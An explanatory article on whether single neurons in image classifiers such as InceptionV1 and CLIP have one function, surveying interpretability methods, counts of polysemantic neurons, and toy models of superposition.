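# Polysemantic and multi-role neurons in vision networks: can a single neuron be assigned one function?

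## What would it mean for a neuron to have one function?

An artificial neural network that classifies images uses arithmetic to turn pixel values into scores for categories such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Layers of small computing units, called neurons, do this arithmetic. No programmer decides what a particular neuron is for. Training adjusts the network's numbers until it classifies images well, and anyone who wants to know what a neuron does has to investigate it afterwards.

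Researchers have found some neurons in vision networks that are easy to describe, such as those with high outputs for curves or dog heads. Other neurons have high outputs for things that look unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, or have outputs that feed into several quite different computations. Whether we can assign a single function to one of these other neurons depends partly on evidence and partly on what "function" means, since researchers use the word in at least three senses, which can give different answers for the same neuron.

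### Neurons and channels

A neuron takes a list of numbers x from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero:

y = max(0, w·x + b)

The last step, the cut at zero, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output y is the neuron's activation. For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights of 0.8, −1.0 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.4. If the inputs are 2, 0.5 and 1, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.0, so the activation is 1.0. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 2, the total drops to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. An earlier neuron can excite a later one through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative weight. The next layer receives the same 0 whether the total is −0.5 or −50.

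Most of the evidence on this subject comes from convolutional networks, in which a neuron receives only a small patch of the preceding layer and the network applies the same weights to every patch. The shared set of weights is called a filter, and the grid of activations it produces, high wherever a patch matches the weights, is called a channel. A channel counts as one neuron because the same weights produce all its values. They pick out the same pattern at every position, so there is one thing to explain, even though the network evaluates the neuron hundreds of times per image, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) points out. Usage varies, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "neuron" only for a channel at a single position.

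### InceptionV1

Most of the case studies concern one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions* as their entry to that year's ImageNet challenge, in which networks sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. Seven versions of the network, with their predictions averaged, won the classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among the five best guesses. A single network given one crop of each photograph had a top-5 error of 10.07%. InceptionV1 is now an old and small classifier, but its size is part of its appeal because a few people can look at a large share of its neurons one by one.

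The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine "Inception modules". Each module sends its input through four parallel branches and stacks the resulting channels into one layer. Three of the branches apply filters that cover 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 positions, and the fourth pools neighbouring values. A ReLU follows every convolution. Pooling steps halve the resolution of the grid, so later layers have fewer positions, though they have more neurons.

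| Layer | Grid of positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 14×14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 |

That makes 5,808 neurons, not counting the narrow layers that compress the input before the larger filters in each module. Researchers usually drop the word "mixed" and put the unit's number after a colon, so 4e:55 is unit 55 of layer mixed4e. Each neuron in mixed4e has 14×14 = 196 activations per image. A neuron in its 1×1 branch has 528 weights, one for every neuron of mixed4d. In the 3×3 branch, a compressing layer first reduces the 528 channels to 160, so a neuron has 9×160 = 1,440 weights.

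After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its grid and uses a final set of weights to compute the 1,000 category scores from these averages. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* found that the layers progress from representing textures and simple patterns in mixed3b, to recognisable things such as eyes, leaves and water in mixed4c, to abstractions close to the final categories in mixed5b.

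### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, fur or a wheel. In the simplest case, a feature has its own neuron, whose activation is high when the property is present. A layer can also represent a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. If three neurons have the activations 2, 0 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the value 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2.0 on that input. A single neuron is the special case of a direction with one non-zero weight, such as (0, 1, 0).

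In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out a programme for studying vision networks at the level of single neurons and weights. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, often to individual neurons. (They use "feature" for the direction itself, while the definition above uses it for the property.) It makes sense to try individual neurons first because the ReLU acts on each one separately. This gives the neurons' axes a special role in the computation, which is why they are called a privileged basis. Features are therefore more likely to line up with neurons, though this isn't guaranteed. A layer may even represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

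A circuit is a subset of neurons or features, together with the weights between them, that carries out one computation. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that recognises dog heads. Over three layers, some neurons respond to heads that face left and a mirrored group responds to heads that face right. The two groups inhibit each other through negative weights. The circuit ends in neurons that take input from both groups and respond to a dog head facing either way.

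### Three senses of "function"

A neuron's function most commonly means its response, the kind of input that activates it strongly. Calling a neuron a curve detector usually means that it responds strongly to curves. Researchers can establish this without looking at anything later in the network, by collecting the photographs that activate the neuron most or by constructing images that activate it strongly.

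"Function" can also refer to what a neuron's output causes later in the network. Evidence about these effects comes from the neuron's outgoing weights and from two kinds of test, attribution and ablation. An attribution estimates how much the neuron contributed to a later value. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* computes it by multiplying the activation by the rate at which a category score changes when that activation rises. An ablation sets the activation to zero, or to its average, and records what changes.

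A neuron's function can also mean the part it plays in a decomposition of the network, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of components, or factors. Several factors can draw on the same neuron, so its function in this sense is its share in each factor that includes it. One common tool for decomposition is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns a large set of factors and describes each input with only a few of them. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five earliest layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many factors as neurons, and reported that the autoencoders split some neurons with mixed responses into parts that were easier to interpret.

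In the simplest case, a neuron's response and its effect point to the same function. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for calling a family of neurons in mixed3b curve detectors. Four were about response: images optimised to excite the neurons contain curves, the photographs that excite them most also contain curves, artificial curves excite them near the expected orientation, and different members of the family respond in turn as a photograph is rotated. The other three were about weights. Earlier detectors of lines and small curves feed the neurons in a pattern suited to finding curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use them as expected, and a hand-written set of weights built on the same idea largely reproduces their behaviour. The two groups of arguments could have disagreed, so their agreement is a finding about these neurons.

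Suppose a neuron, W, has an activation of 3 wherever the image shows a spoked wheel and 0 everywhere else. Judged by its response, W has one function, which is to detect spoked wheels.

Two neurons in the next layer take input from W. One detects cars and has a weight of +0.8 on W, so a wheel adds 2.4 to its total. The other detects clock faces and has a weight of −0.6, so a wheel subtracts 1.8. Wheels and clock faces are both discs with lines radiating from the centre, and the negative weight stops the network from confusing them. Ablating W makes the network miss some cars and mistake some wheels for clocks. Judged by its effects, W therefore has two functions, but whether it performs each one depends on the image. If the clock detector's total is −5 with W active, removing W raises it to −3.2, and the ReLU outputs 0 in both cases.

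Suppose W's layer has two more neurons, G for window glass and F for thin metal frames. Photographs of cars give W, G and F the activations (3, 4, 0), and photographs of bicycles give (3, 0, 4). A method that describes every photograph with as few factors as possible needs only two, a car factor (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a bicycle factor (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying each by five gives the corresponding activations exactly. Both factors include W, but neither means "wheel", and clocks play no part in this. If we add photographs of loose wheels, with activations (3, 0, 0), the network stays the same but the method needs a third factor, most simply (1, 0, 0), which consists of W alone.

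All of these descriptions of W are correct. W can respond only to wheels and still do two jobs. Unlike the other two, W's part in a decomposition depends on the method and the images as well as on the network, so a claim about a neuron's function in that sense is incomplete unless it specifies the decomposition.

### Polysemantic, multifaceted and multi-role neurons

A neuron is monosemantic if one feature explains all its activations. Evidence rarely meets this standard. Olah and colleagues concede that their arguments about curve detectors don't rule out a second kind of stimulus, though they think any such stimulus must be rare or excite the neurons only weakly. In practice, people call a neuron monosemantic when one feature explains its strong activations and nobody has found an important exception.

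A polysemantic neuron responds to several features that seem unrelated. The standard example is neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. People judge relatedness by their own concepts, so inputs that seem unrelated to them may share a property that nobody has named. Olah and colleagues considered that possibility for 4e:55 and rejected it.

A multifaceted neuron responds to inputs that look different but are instances of one concept. For example, *Feature Visualization* shows unit 5a:9 responding to several types of ball that look quite different. Olah and colleagues use "multifaceted" more broadly, to include polysemantic neurons, but the two terms are worth keeping separate. The concept "ball" covers everything that excites 5a:9, so varied inputs don't prove that a neuron has several functions. Whether those inputs count as one concept or several depends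 on how broad a concept the observer will accept, and there is no sharp line between the two.

"Multi-role" describes a neuron's effect, while "polysemantic" and "multifaceted" describe its response. A multi-role neuron contributes to several distinct computations, whatever it responds to. For example, each curve detector in mixed3b responds to a curve in one orientation, a response among the cleanest documented, and its output feeds later neurons that detect circles, spirals and the curvature of solid objects. So a neuron can be both monosemantic and multi-role, and its having many uses is little evidence about whether its response is mixed. Whether such a neuron has one function (signalling a curve) or several (helping to detect circles, helping to detect spirals) depends largely on whether "function" means the neuron's response or its effect.

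The choice matters because researchers hope to understand and edit networks through single neurons. As *Visualizing Weights* notes, anyone with a copy of the network can observe every activation and weight, and the difficulty is knowing what the numbers represent. If each neuron had one function, a list of 5,808 labels would explain most of them. A weight between a neuron labelled "wheel" and one labelled "car" would show that wheels are evidence for cars. Researchers could work through the network connection by connection, or remove an unwanted behaviour by editing the responsible neuron. Polysemantic neurons make even individual weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections, which can't be considered one at a time.

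## How is a neuron's preferred input found, and how many neurons have more than one?

How serious this problem is depends on how common polysemantic neurons are. To count them, researchers must first work out what each neuron responds to. Their methods range from looking through photographs to having another AI model label the neuron. These methods are fairly good at finding what a neuron responds to most strongly, but much worse at finding what else it responds to, so they can easily miss a second meaning.

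### Top-activating images

The simplest way to find a neuron's preferred input is to run many photographs through the network, record the neuron's activation at every position, and look at the image crops that produced the highest activations. If nearly all of them show dog heads, "dog head" is a reasonable first label.

A page of top crops shows a tiny part of a neuron's behaviour. A neuron in mixed4e produces 196 activations per photograph, or 9.8 million over 50,000 photographs, and a page might show nine of them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for cat faces, which appear in 1% of the photographs, and 4 for car fronts, which appear in 10%. Every top crop shows a cat, so the neuron looks monosemantic, but cars account for 80% of its total activation, and later neurons receive its activations for cars as well as for cats.

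Top images also don't show what inhibits a neuron. The ReLU turns every negative total into 0, so researchers have to examine the total before the ReLU or the neuron's negative input weights.

A neuron's preferred input is also hard to identify when things occur together in photographs. Dogs often wear collars, so a set of dog crops may not show whether the neuron responds to the head or the collar.

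### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation deals with the collar problem by constructing an image from scratch. It searches for the image x that maximises

a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. The search starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Without the penalty, the search tends to end in an unrecognisable pattern that nevertheless excites the neuron strongly. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth areas of colour.

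Each search produces one image, so for a neuron with several kinds of preferred input, the result may show only one kind or an odd mixture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, started the search from a different point for each kind of image. They used a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For an output neuron such as "bell pepper", they recorded the 4,096 activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in that category produced in a late layer. They reduced each photograph's activations to a point in two dimensions and grouped the points into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a search from each blurred average.

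The ten searches for the bell pepper neuron produced clearly different pictures, such as a single red pepper on a white background and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the pictures included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the storefront seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues did the same for hidden neurons, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated each neuron most. They concluded that neurons in every layer are multifaceted, and more so in higher layers.

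This method doesn't show how many facets a neuron has, because the researchers chose the number ten and the clustering step returns ten clusters whether the images fall naturally into two groups or twenty. The varied pictures also don't show that the bell pepper neuron is polysemantic, since one concept covers all ten, as it does for the neuron that responds to balls.

Feature visualisations can also show something other than what a neuron responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualisations, including half-finished ones. The altered neuron might pass on a feather neuron's response when the input is a photograph, but a donut neuron's response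 during feature visualisation, so the finished picture shows a donut. Altering the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues' test of an unaltered InceptionV1 matters more. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, the visualisation and the photographs should activate similar neurons in the earlier layers. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. It was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualisation therefore activates the right output neuron, but largely through different earlier neurons than the photographs do.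 They tested only output neurons, whose correct category is known in advance, so the result is weaker evidence against visualisations of neurons in early layers, such as curve detectors.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for functions as varied as neural networks, knowing a neuron's highest and lowest activations and exactly which images produce them is not enough to predict which of the two a new image's activation will be closer to. There is always another function with the same two extremes and very different values in between. This is a worst-case result, and trained neurons may be more predictable. Still, top photographs have the same limitation, and a better optimiser wouldn't remove it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

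### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's eye with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which labels about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron they set a cut-off that only 0.5% of its activations across the dataset exceed. They then enlarged the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and counted every pixel above the cut-off as active. The score for a neuron and a concept is the intersection over union, added up over the dataset:

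IoU = overlap / union

The overlap is the number of pixels that are both active and part of the concept. The union is the number that are active, part of the concept, or both. Suppose a neuron has 400 active pixels, the concept covers 1,000, and they share 100. The union is 400 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,300, so the IoU is 100/1,300 = 0.077.

Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, so this neuron passes even though 300 of its 400 active pixels lie off the concept and could all show something else. The threshold has to be fairly low because the cut-off keeps the active area small. Even if all 400 active pixels lay on the concept, the IoU would be only 400/1,000 = 0.4. The threshold still rules out some candidates, since randomly rotating a layer's axes reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%.

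A neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring label, so their method doesn't count polysemantic neurons. Some of their example units may be polysemantic, though. In a version of InceptionV1 that classifies scenes, unit 225 of layer 4e responded to horses and dogs, and unit 759 to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues describe both as generalisations of a concept, which is more debatable for ellipsoids and jets than for horses and dogs.

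The automatic labels vary in quality. Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the top patches for AlexNet neurons that people had already interpreted, and asked whether the automatic label described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and patterns.

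### Formulas instead of single labels

A single word can't describe a neuron that responds to two things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the IoU score but let the label be a logical formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron has the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which suggests that the neuron responds to water that isn't blue.

OR is the important operator for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron has 400 active pixels, 220 on cats and 180 on cars, and each concept covers 1,000 pixels. The IoU is 220/1,180 = 0.19 for "cat", 180/1,220 = 0.15 for "car", and 400/2,000 = 0.20 for "cat OR car". Although "cat" covers only 55% of the active pixels and "cat OR car" covers all of them, their scores are nearly the same because adding cars enlarges the union as well as the overlap.

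There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas kept the ten best single concepts, extended each with another concept, kept the ten best results, and repeated this up to a fixed length. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this can miss the best formula and offers a search that is certain to find it. Mu and Andreas's approach also depends on images with labelled areas, as *CoSy* (2024) notes.

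Mu and Andreas applied their search to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained for scene recognition, using 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas with ten concepts. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, reaches 0.17, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

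They then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things.

That 31% depends heavily on human judgement. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, one neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but Mu and Andreas saw from the images that the neuron responds to vertical rails, a concept Broden has no label for. A program that judged only the words would have called these 28 neurons polysemantic too, raising the share to 68 of 128, or 53%. Some of the remaining 40 neurons may also respond to a single property that the researchers didn't notice. But an average IoU of 0.099 leaves much of the activity unexplained, and that activity may include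 more unrelated responses.

The formulas also cover only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) therefore divided each neuron's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each. The hypothetical neuron that activates at 10 for cats and 4 for cars could then be labeled "cat" in its highest range and "car" in a lower one.

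### Labels from vision-language models

Labelling images pixel by pixel is expensive, and any fixed list of concepts will have gaps like the one for vertical rails. Newer methods therefore take their words from models trained on images and text together. The most widely used is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. A program can use CLIP to calculate how well any word fits any picture.

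Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) label neurons using CLIP in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They collect the images that activate a neuron most, typically 30, crop each to the relevant part, and average the crops' CLIP embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). The neuron gets the candidate label whose embedding is most similar to this average, or no label if none is similar enough. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, the average would lie between the two groups, and the nearest label might fit neither. Dreyer and colleagues also provide a measure of polysemanticity, which can flag such neurons.

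A language model can also write the label in its own words. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, did this for LLaVA 1.5, a language model that accepts images, so the results don't apply directly to pure image networks. They showed GPT-4o a few of the samples that most activated a neuron, with the active areas highlighted, and asked for a one-sentence explanation. To test the explanation, they used a segmentation program to mark the matching parts of other images, then calculated the correlation between the marked area and the neuron's real activations. A perfect score is 1.

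The average correlation for 800 neurons that respond mainly to images was 0.160, and explanations based on random samples did nearly as well, at 0.140. Part of the problem is the test, in which the segmentation program gives each area a 1 or a 0 while real activations vary. Even so, 0.160 is low, and a fluent sentence about a neuron may explain little of what it does.

Xu and colleagues also sorted all 352,256 neurons in LLaVA's feed-forward layers by the kind of input that activates them. They confidently assigned a neuron to a class if over 80% of its top 50 samples were of that kind. About 5.4% of neurons responded to images, 14.2% to text, 5.5% to both and 5.7% to neither, which leaves about 69% without a clear class. These percentages don't measure how many neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron responds to both pictures of doughnuts and text about doughnuts, but most people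 would say it has one meaning.

### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

A more direct test of an explanation is whether people can use it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) showed participants nine images that excite a neuron strongly and nine that excite it very little, then asked them which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 neurons in nine networks and collected over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

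With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, and this varied little between networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Neither more parameters nor more training images made neurons easier to predict, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every network.

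The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also took the new photographs from less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations as examples it fell close to chance. They considered whether weaker activations might belong to a different kind of behaviour, but found that the activations form a single smooth peak. I don't think this rules out a second kind of behaviour, because two overlapping features could also produce one smooth peak.

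The test is also a poor measure of how many meanings a neuron has. If the nine example images include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly pick a photograph of a car without seeing any connection between the two. A high score means only that people can predict the neuron's strong responses.

### Neurons for ideas in CLIP

OpenAI reported a more favourable result in its 2021 paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The researchers examined one version of CLIP with feature visualisations and top-activating images, and described the majority of the neurons as "readily interpretable". Some of these neurons respond to very different inputs. One responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$".

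OpenAI describes these as multifaceted neurons at a higher level of abstraction. A photograph of a spider and a printed word share almost no shapes or colours, so this description depends on accepting an idea, such as "Spider-Man" or "finance", as one feature. An experiment on the finance neuron lends this some support. Activating the neuron with dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, so the text and the piggy banks have at least one effect in common later in the network.

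"The majority" is an imprecise count, and interpretable neurons don't fully explain the network. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. They suspect that the information is encoded as a direction in activation space or in a more complicated structure.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to automate the verdict. They worked with two late stages of ResNet-50, called layer3 and layer4. For each neuron they cut out the 50 image patches with the highest activations, converted them into CLIP's numbers and sorted them into between two and five clusters. The index is a product of three scores:

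- S measures how well separated the clusters are.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the category labels of the images.
- D measures how far the best name for each cluster is ahead of the second-best name.

Gupta and Kumar compare each score with its values on randomised data and rescale it so that 0.5 means chance and values near 1 mean well above chance. A neuron at chance on all three scores has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125. In layer4, a real neuron had a higher index than a randomised one 98.7% of the time. The median index in layer4 was above the 75th percentile in layer3. One high-scoring neuron's top patches split into column-like structures and foliage.

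Gupta and Kumar's calibration results for S are hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. The randomised data are supposed to lack clusters, but they describe making them by rotating all the patches' numbers together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should remain and S should be near chance for every neuron. Yet they report that S separates real from randomised neurons perfectly.

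A high index also may not mean that a neuron responds to unrelated features, because none of the three scores measures whether the clusters differ in meaning. For example, a neuron for dog faces whose top patches fall into two breeds could have well-separated clusters that match the category labels and have clear names. This neuron would be multifaceted by the usual definition. The naming score is also unstable, since its values under two CLIP text encoders had a correlation of only 0.21.

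To check that the clusters matter to the neuron, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring neurons, replaced the most exciting patch in an image with another patch, and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. Patches from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters cause the activation. But if the neuron responds strongly to both clusters, a patch from either should excite it. The drop may mean that a patch excites the neuron only in suitable surroundings, and it weakens the test as evidence that the neuron has two independent meanings.

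### Neurons that recur in different networks

The most recent large study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), selects neurons without using concept labels. It ran the same images through two separately trained networks and looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are pairs of neurons, one in each network, that are each other's closest match by correlation. The idea is that a neuron with one important feature is likely to have a counterpart in another network, while each network mixes its remaining features in its own way.

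As vision models grew from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, their total number of neurons rose about 15-fold, from 40,000 to 600,000. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as that total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, which implies a 4-fold to 7-fold rise. Their share of all neurons would therefore fall to between a quarter and a half of its starting value. Dravid and colleagues also found that Rosetta neurons become more selective in larger models, while the growing share of other neurons stays less selective.

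This may explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger networks. They chose neurons at random, and an average over random neurons can stay the same as networks grow if only a shrinking minority becomes clearer. Their largest network was also far smaller than 5 billion parameters. However, a match between two networks is only indirect evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. Two networks could learn the same mixture of features, particularly if those features share a shape or often occur together.

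### Why the counts disagree

Only Mu and Andreas give a percentage of polysemantic neurons, and it applies to one layer of one small network. The other results are hard to compare with it because the researchers differed in which concepts they allowed, which activations they examined and how they judged whether two inputs were related.

| Study | Concepts allowed | Activations examined | Judge of relatedness |
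|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | 1,105 labelled concepts, in formulas | Top 0.5% | The researchers |
| OpenAI | Any idea a person can name | Strongest | The researchers |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | No list | Extremes, then the 99th to 85th percentile | Crowd workers |
| Gupta and Kumar | 200 categories and 67 general concepts | Top 50 patches | CLIP |
| Dravid and colleagues | None needed to find matches | All | Correlation with another network |

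Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on the list of concepts used to describe it. A neuron that responds to both horses and dogs is polysemantic if the list contains only "horse" and "dog", but monosemantic if it also contains "four-legged animal".

The range of activations examined has a more predictable effect on the count. A neuron that activates at 10 for cats and 4 for cars would be counted as monosemantic in a study of only the top patches, but polysemantic in one that includes middling activations. Including weaker activations will usually reveal more meanings, though at some point they may be noise that doesn't affect later neurons. Counts based on top images are therefore more likely to miss polysemantic neurons than to include monosemantic ones by mistake, provided that the method for judging whether images are related is sound.

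This condition matters because CLIP learned from captions, so it probably treats things with related names as similar and may separate things that merely share a shape, such as wheels and clock faces. An index built on CLIP could therefore count two clusters for a neuron that responds to one shape. Human judgment also has limits. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives neurons a high score when their top images show the same thing, and compares the score with the opinions of 71 people who judged pairs of image sets. When two neurons' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, people agreed with the ranking 93.5% of the time. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7%, barely better than chance. Counting polysemantic neurons requires a cutoff on such a scale, and the classification of neurons close to the cutoff is largely arbitrary.

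## Why might training put unrelated features in one neuron?

An early clue came from a circuit for cars that Olah and colleagues traced through InceptionV1. Neuron 4c:447, which responds to cars, takes input from neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights follow the layout of a car, so windows excite it near the top of its input patch and wheels excite it near the bottom.

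The weights leading out of 4c:447 spread the car feature over several neurons in the next layer, mixed4d, that mainly detect dogs, although one might expect that layer to contain another car detector, perhaps a better one. The activation of one of these dog neurons alone doesn't show whether the image contains a dog or a car.

Olah and colleagues noted that neuron 4c:447 had already separated cars from dogs in an earlier layer. They concluded that the network must mix the two later because doing so is useful, not because it can't tell them apart, and suggested that mixing saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still recover the dog feature, and the network can store the car feature without giving it a neuron of its own. They called this superposition.

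### More directions than neurons

The idea that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons comes partly from earlier research on language. Arora and colleagues suggested that when a word has several meanings, the list of numbers representing it may be a sum of separate lists, one for each meaning.

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If each feature has its own such direction, a later neuron can read one feature without picking up the others. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit can grow exponentially with n, but the features then interfere, meaning that an active feature also changes the readings for other features.

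*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two dimensions. Red has the direction (1, 0), green has (−0.5, 0.87) and blue has (−0.5, −0.87), so they are 120° apart. If only red is present, the reading is 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, which leaves the correct answer. If red and green are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well if a ReLU follows the readings and the features rarely occur together.

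### A network small enough to check

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. Nobody has a complete list of the features in photographs, so they generated artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden values, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

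h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes a reading along each feature's direction, and b adds a bias to each reading. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with the error for each feature multiplied by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Some features are more important than others, meaning they help more with a given task. A floppy-ear detector, for instance, is valuable to a network that must distinguish many breeds of dog.

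Without the ReLU, the trained network always gave each of the m most important features its own dimension and did not represent the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity, as Elhage and colleagues show for five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the two most important each got a dimension. At 80% sparsity, the network represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

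Sparsity matters because features interfere with each other only when they are active together. At sparsity S, when one of the five features is active, the chance that the other four are all inactive is S⁴. This is 6% at 50% sparsity and 66% at 90% sparsity, so at 90% sparsity the network usually has only one active feature to reconstruct.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose the five features A to E are equally important and have directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart in that order. If only A is active, with a value of 1, its own reading is 1. Its neighbours B and E each read cos 72° = 0.31. C and D, which are 144° away from A, read cos 144° = −0.81, which the ReLU turns into 0. Without a bias, the network's output would be correct for A but slightly above 0 for B and E, even though they are inactive.

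Adding a bias of −0.31 to every reading reduces the two neighbours to zero and A to 0.69. This lowers the total squared error from 0.19 to 0.10. The table below shows the output for several combinations of active features, each with a value of 1.

| Active features | A′ | B′ | C′ | D′ | E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
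| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, the network reads both correctly, because each adds 0.31 to the other's reading, which cancels the bias. When A and C are active together, they reduce each other's readings below zero and both add to the reading for B, so the network misses A and C and detects B, which is absent. When all five features are active, their directions add up to zero, so the network can't distinguish this input from an empty one.

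Training can partly correct the loss of strength by making the directions longer, as Elhage and colleagues found in their pentagons. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature with a value of 1 gives an output of 1.00, and the outputs for its neighbours stay at 0. But a lone feature with a value of 0.5 gives only 0.28, so weak features are still underestimated.

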